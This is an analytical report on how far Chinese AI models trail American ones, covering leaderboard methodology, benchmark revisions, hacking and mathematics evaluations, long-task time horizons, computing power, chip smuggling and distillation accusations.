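Developers can also tune their models to the site. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that private testing of several versions of a model can distort the rankings. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker reason to think that the gap between the countries is too small. American companies can tune their models too, and the best-known accusation concerns Meta's Llama 4. (Meta disputed it.)

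By July, Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on votes, and beaten the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old at the time. On Epoch AI's scale, however, K3 was about five months behind.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on each model instead of collecting votes. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the results:

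index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's score on one test, and each w is the weight the company gives that test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, which uses nine tests and divides the weight equally among office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The largest weights, 15% each, go to long office projects, changes to open-source software, scientific work done through a computer terminal, and factual questions on which models lose credit for making up answers.

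Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) recorded a July score of 57 for K3 on the version in use when it came out. That put K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 but ahead of Opus 4.8 at 56. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3, and Opus 4.8 had come out 49 days before. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from these gaps between models with similar scores, and 2.9 months from trend lines. On Epoch AI's scale, the same methods gave 4.4 to 5.3 months and 6.1 months.

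The choice of tests probably explains most of this difference. By scaling01's count, agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and K3 was strong at both. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on realistic professional tasks, K3 scored 1,668, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,494 for GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI's index also draws on advanced mathematics, where K3 was much weaker.

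Weighting also matters, because the Artificial Analysis index counts a percentage point on an easy test as much as one on a hard test with the same weight. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty.

Critics of such averages often add that scores bunch together near the top of a scale that ends at 100. Bunching makes score gaps look small, but it can't shorten a lag measured from the models ranked next to a given model, because it doesn't change their order. It can affect trend lines, however, and scaling01's trend lines for this index showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027.

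Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, used Artificial Analysis's own data to show how much the choice of tests matters. On the headline index, the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to the lag reached zero around December 3, 2026. When Dborin measured the lag on 18 separate benchmarks instead, the average was just under five months and had hardly changed over the whole period. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests the lag had grown moderately.

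Dborin offered the December date as a warning against trusting a single index, not as a serious forecast. The open-weight models were catching up quickly on the kinds of tasks that counted heavily toward the headline score.

### What happened when the tests changed

Artificial Analysis revises its index often, so gaps in points can't be compared directly across versions. The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* that the top score fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026 when a new version introduced harder tests. But when the company scores the same two models on both versions, any change in the gap must come from the tests. Three such pairs are available for 2026.

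| Revision | American model | Chinese model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 to 4.1 (June) | GPT-5.5: 60, then 55 | Kimi K2.6: 54, then 43 | 6 points | 12 points |
| Version 4.1 to 4.3 (by October) | Claude Fable 5: 60, then 50 | Kimi K3: 57, then 44 | 3 points | 6 points |
| Version 4.3.2 to 5 (October) | Claude Opus 5.5: 58, then 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55, then 46 | 3 points | 12 points |

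The gap at least doubled each time.

Newer American models also widened the gap, as K3's results show. In July, K3 was 3 points behind the leader, Fable 5. On version 4.3, it was 6 points behind Fable 5 and 9 points behind the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which led with 53 points each, according to results reproduced by The Code. The new tests had therefore added 3 points to K3's deficit, and the new American models had added another 3.

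In October the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from three points to twelve only because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23, and it scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the tests, which put it fourth (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported the next day that Opus 5.5 had 58. On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, on which Opus 5.5 still led with 58 but K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

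The press soon reported the revised figure without this history. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models and added that it had at times ranked fourth. The fourth-place ranking came from the old version of the leaderboard. The 11-to-12-point gap matches the October scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on the new version, so it leaves out later American releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place the day after version 5 came out.

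### Why the October revision hurt Chinese models

Harder tests may spread all the scores out, which could explain some of the earlier changes but doesn't fit October well. The American leaders moved closer together, with Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrinking from 5 points on the old tests to 1 on the new ones. Meanwhile, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 11 behind it. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also fell, from 44 points on version 4.3 to 32 on version 5.

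Another explanation is that Chinese developers tuned their models to public tests. Version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, launched in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), raised the share based on private or held-out material from 20% to 40%. The stated aim was to prevent gaming. Version 5 raised the share to 60%. One would expect this pattern if Chinese models owed more of their scores to practice on public tests.

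But the company also changed the kinds of work it tested. It dropped GDPval-AA, on which K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, and gave 15% of the weight to FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test from Cognition. A model gets credit on FrontierCode only if its change is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. A model that writes working but untidy code could do worse on it even if it had never practiced on the old tests.

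K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on FrontierCode, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% but finished 4 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the whole index, so FrontierCode can't explain why K3.1 Pro trails that model. It may explain part of the gap with Opus 5.5. Tuning to public tests remains a plausible cause of the October drop, but separating its effect from that of the change in the work tested would require private and public versions of the same tasks.

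### Raschka's lags in days

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index with version 5 as a single scale that stays comparable over time. Raschka used it in December to calculate how many days each major open-weight model trailed the closed frontier when its weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
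| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag halved between DeepSeek-R1 and K3.1 Pro, but three Chinese releases in almost two years are weak evidence of a trend. K3.1 Pro's lag had also grown to 93 days by December 3, the date the line in Dborin's chart reached zero.

Raschka's 95-day lag for K3 is also about twice as long as the lag scaling01 found on the July version of the Intelligence Index. Part of the difference is that Raschka dated K3 from the release of its weights, which came after Moonshot announced the model. The change of index may account for the rest.

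All the Chinese lags in the table are still shorter than the seven-month average lag on Epoch AI's index. With a constant scale, we can compare K3.1 Pro fairly with DeepSeek-R1, but which abilities should count remains an open question.

Among open-weight models alone, China was ahead: Raschka put K3.1 Pro about three months in front of Amazon's Ergo.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6%

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 6% gap in June 2026 on "top AI benchmarks", but doesn't list the benchmarks. It mentions one ranking, LiveBench, in which Chinese models took two places, but doesn't say whether the 6% comes from it.

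The article gives no formula either, so "6%" could mean six percentage points or 6% of the leader's score. If the American leader scored 80 out of 100, the best Chinese model would score 74 under the first reading and about 75 under the second. The difference is small here, but it matters when comparing the figure with others.

The fall from 9% to 6% in one month is better evidence about one release than about the two countries' rates of progress. The article links the narrowing to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which topped a global ranking for agentic coding. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea argued that Moonshot's Kimi showed Z.ai's success was "not a one-off".

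### What leaderboards measure well

Arena is a good test of which answers people like. Its users judge answers as ordinary customers would, and they bring their own requests, so a developer can't memorize an answer key. It works especially well where users can see the quality directly, as in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). K3 ranked first in that category, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

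The Artificial Analysis index comes closer to measuring how useful a model is at work. scaling01 rejects it as a measure of general ability but calls it a measure of "everyday usefulness" that correlates well with users' experience. Dborin also finds that it fits people's impressions of the models fairly well.

For a company choosing a model, that may be the most useful thing to know, especially alongside the price. In July Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on its tests, about half the $1.80 for Opus 4.8, which scored a point lower. A business whose work resembled those tests had good reason to consider K3, even though it trailed on Epoch AI's scale. But the index is mainly in English and based on text, so it's a poorer guide for a company whose customers write in Chinese.

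## Lags on private tests, hacking, mathematics and long tasks

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the model's scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, 24 of them tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, very long texts or advanced mathematics. Outside testers mostly find longer lags in those three fields than on the leaderboards. The lag also tends to be longer on private benchmarks than on public ones.

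### Private and public benchmarks

An analysis posted on LessWrong in spring 2026 compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Open-weight models were about eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The gap on both kinds was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference from July 2024 on.

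For most of the benchmarks, the researchers divided the scores into steps of 5%. They measured the time between a closed model first passing a step and an open-weight model passing the same one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same steps on January 20, 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of 4.3 months. The researchers smoothed about 110 such gaps over time to get the two trends.

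Gaps measured this way are longer than a lag measured on release day, because a new model often passes several steps at once. The highest step it passes gives its lag at release, while the lowest gives roughly the lag on the day before, when an older model was still the best open one. The analysis includes both, so its figure of eight to ten months can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. The comparison between private and public benchmarks is fairer, since the researchers treated both the same way.

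The analysis still has weaknesses. Few benchmarks cover every major model, so Claude Opus 4.7 had to judge at each step whether an untested model would have reached the same score first. The researchers sometimes overruled it, always to include a gap it had rejected. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores for their own models.

Two other problems probably make the private lag look too long. Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private, and the exposure that most worried the researchers favored closed American models. Testers also avoid sending secret tasks to a Chinese developer's servers, so they run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise to store nothing. Faults in a host's setup can make a model perform slightly worse. The researchers didn't measure either effect, so the true difference between the private and public lags may be smaller than the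 factor of two they found.

### Why private tests might show a longer lag

The simplest explanation is that the answers leaked into the training data. Public test questions circulate on the web, and a developer that doesn't filter them out trains its model on the answers. The leak would show up as lower scores on equally difficult questions written after the model was trained.

A developer can also tune a model to a known test without seeing the answers, by training it on many tasks of the same type. New questions in the same format wouldn't reveal this tuning. A tester would have to change the format, or give the model real work in the same field, and see whether it kept its advantage. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that K3 had a "brittleness" that made him suspect this kind of tuning. Clark works for a competitor and offered no test results in support.

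Another possible explanation for the lag on private tests is that Chinese models have a narrower range of abilities. If so, they should also lag on public tests of unfamiliar kinds of work, and they do in hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's widest gap in CAISI's evaluation was on a public set of hacking challenges, and K3 later did badly on another public set. Leaked questions can't explain those results, since a leak would have raised the scores.

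The LessWrong data can't settle the matter, because the private benchmarks test different abilities from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like an effect of secrecy. Here, as with October's revision of the Artificial Analysis index, public and private versions of the same test would give better evidence. A model that did much better on the public version would probably have trained on it, while one that did equally well on both but poorly on other tests in the same field would more likely be tuned or narrow.

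### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates a lag of four to seven months. The estimate covers only hacking and combines two kinds of test.

One hacking test is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to problems for people with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI also estimated from its own tests that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking.

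The other is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when new. V4 Pro's lag on this network was therefore longer than seven months, and the top of the published range is accurate only for GLM-5.2.

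UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the lag has since shrunk is strongest for the short tasks, because the institute left newer tasks out of that set to keep it comparable with earlier results. The institute hasn't published the 2025 results themselves.

The longer lag on the network is harder to interpret. Clark thought it fitted the idea that open-weight models generalize less well. But as UK AISI points out, a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the results don't distinguish the two.

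The estimate also gives little information about the largest recent American gains. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had recorded. A four-month lag in June therefore didn't mean that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in August.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The American lead at the top was clear in July, when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, with credit for partial progress.

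| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, with partial credit | 24% | 32% | Well above K3 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | Not compared here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not compared here | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 in a month and finished the simulated attack once, but counting only full exploits hides that improvement. Still, zero successes in 41 tasks is unlikely to be just bad luck, because a model with a true success rate above about 7% would score zero less than one time in 20.

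UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into a lag in months. Their overall hacking score for K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most each model could do. Ordinary customers can't use those models without them. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so the comparison is a poor guide to which model would be more useful for crime, though it measures ability well.

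### GLM-5.3

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% at finding software flaws in the company's own tests, about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%. A developer that published only the first result could have claimed parity in hacking.

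In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly described the model as strong at building complete exploits without help. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they report that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials on a private test, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2. That places GLM-5.3 between Opus 4.6, from February, and Mythos Preview, from April, a lag of roughly four to six months. Successes were so rare that the difference between 4% and 6% may be due to chance.

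In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, six to seven months. The estimate uses a hacking version of Epoch's capability index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit building. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that index's trend. After a jump that large, a small difference in a Chinese model's score can change its estimated lag by months.

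### A lag that a developer chooses

Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement over K3. Some of K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is deliberate, but Moonshot hasn't said how many months of lag the missing 9.5 points represent.

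China's lag depends on its best model, so one developer's restraint has a limited effect. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts lowered the best Chinese score by about five points. Restraint could matter more if the law required it. In October China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reported.

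A shortage of hacking material in its training data is unlikely to be the main reason K3 scored so low on hacking in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Moonshot might have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, which contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and its hacking score was more than double K3's even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material.

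### Mathematics and visual reasoning

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. K3 solved about 39% of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

That gap of about 50 points probably represents less time than it seems, because American scores had risen so quickly. GPT-5 Pro scored only 13% on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in October 2025. If the best score then climbed steadily to 90% by July 2026, it passed 39% around January, six months before K3. Scores actually rise in jumps, so this is a rough estimate. scaling01 found a longer lag in Epoch AI's first FrontierMath results for K3, which placed K3 behind the then seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, but didn't say whether that was true of Tier 4 or only of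 the easier problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI uses to score Tier 4, along with their solutions. This could have inflated its models' results, but it can't account for most of the gap. A model that scores 90% has solved about 43 problems. Even if an OpenAI model solved all 28 only because the company had access to them, it would still have solved about 15 of the 20 that the company had never seen. Anthropic's models also scored far above K3.

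Lags of this length also occur outside mathematics. In September, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging the state of half-built IKEA furniture from photographs, though the test uses only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture.

### Long tasks

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's is about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure indicates a task's difficulty in terms of human working time, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

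METR has tested few Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year. The last Chinese model in METR's update log is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A reader of the LessWrong analysis gave that model's time horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

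A much shorter lag appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a September report from the organization behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. It estimated that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should manage tasks of about seven hours.

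Mozilla's 4.4-month figure is an extrapolation for the Chinese models of 2026, although Mozilla calls it "measured", because METR's log lists none of those models. In spring 2026, *louismegatron's Shortform* noted that the current version of METR's data, which Mozilla used, had no Chinese models at all. In Mozilla's fit, the open-weight horizon doubles every 3.9 months, which would put open-weight models in the lead within a year. But the LessWrong analysis, which included METR's results among its benchmarks, found that the overall gap was growing.

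louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match American ones on METR's older data if users simply ran them twice, and would still cost less. If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 50% of tasks on average, a second attempt may add little, because the model may never solve some of them. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises the average from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if every task had even odds. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked.

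METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so even a new test of a Chinese model might not show how far it is from the strongest American ones.

### Lags by ability

In the table, the two LessWrong figures average gaps over many score levels, and the others compare particular models or trends.

| Ability | Test | Chinese or open-weight models | Date | Lag in months |
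|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, private tests | LessWrong analysis, 8 benchmarks | Open-weight models | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Mixed, public tests | LessWrong analysis, 9 benchmarks | Open-weight models | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Hacking, short tasks | UK AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking, simulated network | UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Almost 7 |
| Hacking, simulated network | UK AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | More than 7 |
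| Hacking, exploit building | Anthropic's private test | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | About 4 to 6 |
| Hacking, combined | Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Mathematics, hardest problems | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 6, if scores rose steadily |
| Mathematics, level not stated | FrontierMath, first results | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | More than 7 |
| Visual reasoning | Epoch AI's IKEA test | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 |
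| Long software tasks | METR's time horizon | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 8 |
| Long software tasks | Mozilla's fit to METR's data | Open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4, extrapolated |

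## Computing power and unreleased models

The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models' scores trail those of the best American models by only a few months. This lag is measured only on released models, so it doesn't account for any that labs are using privately.

### The two countries' computing power

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's rated speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. A newer chip can count as several H100s, and a weaker one as a fraction of an H100.

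Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are weak.

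The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Together, the 7% estimate and the 81,000 figure imply that Colossus 2 has more than a million.

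China can't quickly close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Other Chinese companies also supply chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025 and that Huawei made about half of those sales (Chan 2026, citing the research firm IDC). Doubling Huawei's output to account for the other suppliers would still leave China's total below a tenth of Nvidia's.

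Spending follows the same pattern. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Chan. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

| Measure | United States | China | Date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power acquired (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Since 2022 | Leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
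| Share of large clusters' performance (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Many Chinese clusters are undisclosed |
| A leading data center, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Over 1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | November 2026 | Estimated partly from satellite images |
| Chip output of the leading designer, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 2026, forecast | Huawei's output could be up to 6% of Nvidia's |
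| Planned investment (Chan) | $650 billion in one year (four companies) | $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | April 2026 | Covers only one Chinese company |

The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies still get them by smuggling and renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total and roughly as much as xAI alone had. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

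A higher figure may be right for 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, almost nine times the power of the computing equipment at Horinger. Part of their evidence is that Chinese records show 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwanese records show leaving for China. Some of those servers are ordinary, unrestricted ones, but servers on some routes through Southeast Asia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware.

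Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included rented chips and put China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of a world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%, and even 24% is far below the American share.

These national totals don't show how much computing power the leading labs have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside those labs. The ratio between the two countries' leading labs could therefore be larger or smaller than the seven-to-one ratio between the countries.

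### Training compute for individual models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in units of 10^24 FLOP, alongside the index scores from its data to December 2025.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
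| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
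| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

xAI introduced Grok 3 four weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The ratio of their training compute is

(350 × 10^24) / (4.0 × 10^24) ≈ 88

Grok 3 scored 138.7 and R1 scored 139.3, a difference well within the margin of error, although xAI had used almost 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3.

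Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, so the 90-fold difference overstates DeepSeek's efficiency relative to American labs in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week after Grok 3, scored 2.3 points higher than R1 with about eight times R1's compute. R1 also reasons at length before answering, while the version of Grok 3 in the table does not. Grok 3 mini, a smaller model run with high reasoning effort, scored 140.7.

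American labs can also train models with relatively little compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about a fifth more compute than R1 and got nearly the same score, though it came out almost seven months later. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with an estimated one-eighth of the compute.

The estimates are least certain for the leading American models, which matter most to the comparison. OpenAI has not published its figure for GPT-5, and Epoch AI has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Neither training compute nor DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost includes failed runs or earlier experiments.

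### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

A gap in computing power can be converted into months in the same way as a gap in scores. If the leader's supply grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/k of that supply is behind by

ln(k) / ln(g) years

Stanford HAI reports that world AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the American supply grew at that rate, a 7.2-fold gap equals about 20 months of growth. That is more than twice the average lag on Epoch AI's index.

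One reason for the difference is that training a single model takes only a small part of a country's chips. Horinger is rated at 1.6 × 10^20 eight-bit operations a second. If training runs at half that speed, because it needs more precise arithmetic, and the chips achieve 40% of what remains, Horinger could repeat R1's training in about a day and a half, GPT-5's in 24 days and Grok 3's in about four months. Huawei's immature software would probably slow all of these runs. China still has enough chips to train models of this size, but the shortage limits how many such runs its labs can do.

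Chinese labs have also worked hard on efficiency, largely because they had to. Chan describes their heavy use of mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some of a model's parameters are active for each token. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Its estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken almost 11 times as much compute. Other savings come from storing numbers with fewer digits and from letting the model skip parts of a long text. American labs use such methods too, so efficiency narrows the gap only to the extent that Chinese labs are better at it or more committed to it.

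Following is also cheaper than leading, because the first lab to try a new approach has to spend money on dead ends without knowing whether the approach will work. OpenAI's o1 models showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do it, but it knew it could be done, and it released R1 four months later. This advantage lasts only while there is somebody to follow, so it helps explain a short lag better than it supports a forecast that China will overtake the United States.

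### The evidence for distillation

A follower can get more direct help by distilling the leader's model, which means training on its answers. Training the stronger model to solve the problems took a lot of compute, and the follower's training compute doesn't include it.

Chan testified that Anthropic had reported large-scale distillation campaigns by several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. The three American companies have since begun sharing information to stop such campaigns.

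The pressure rose in the autumn. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site iFeng, She Zongming (2026) mentions action by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, another complaint from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation.

Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 came from distillation. According to She, a company representative credited original architectural changes, including a new way of handling long texts and a new version of mixture-of-experts. The denial doesn't quite conflict with the accusation, because a developer can invent a better architecture and still train it partly on a rival's answers.

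The accusers are competitors with a commercial interest, but they also have the best evidence, since only they can see who is sending the queries. They can tell from their records that a lab collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its model. Chan thinks distillation helps only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because the labs' published research contains real innovations.

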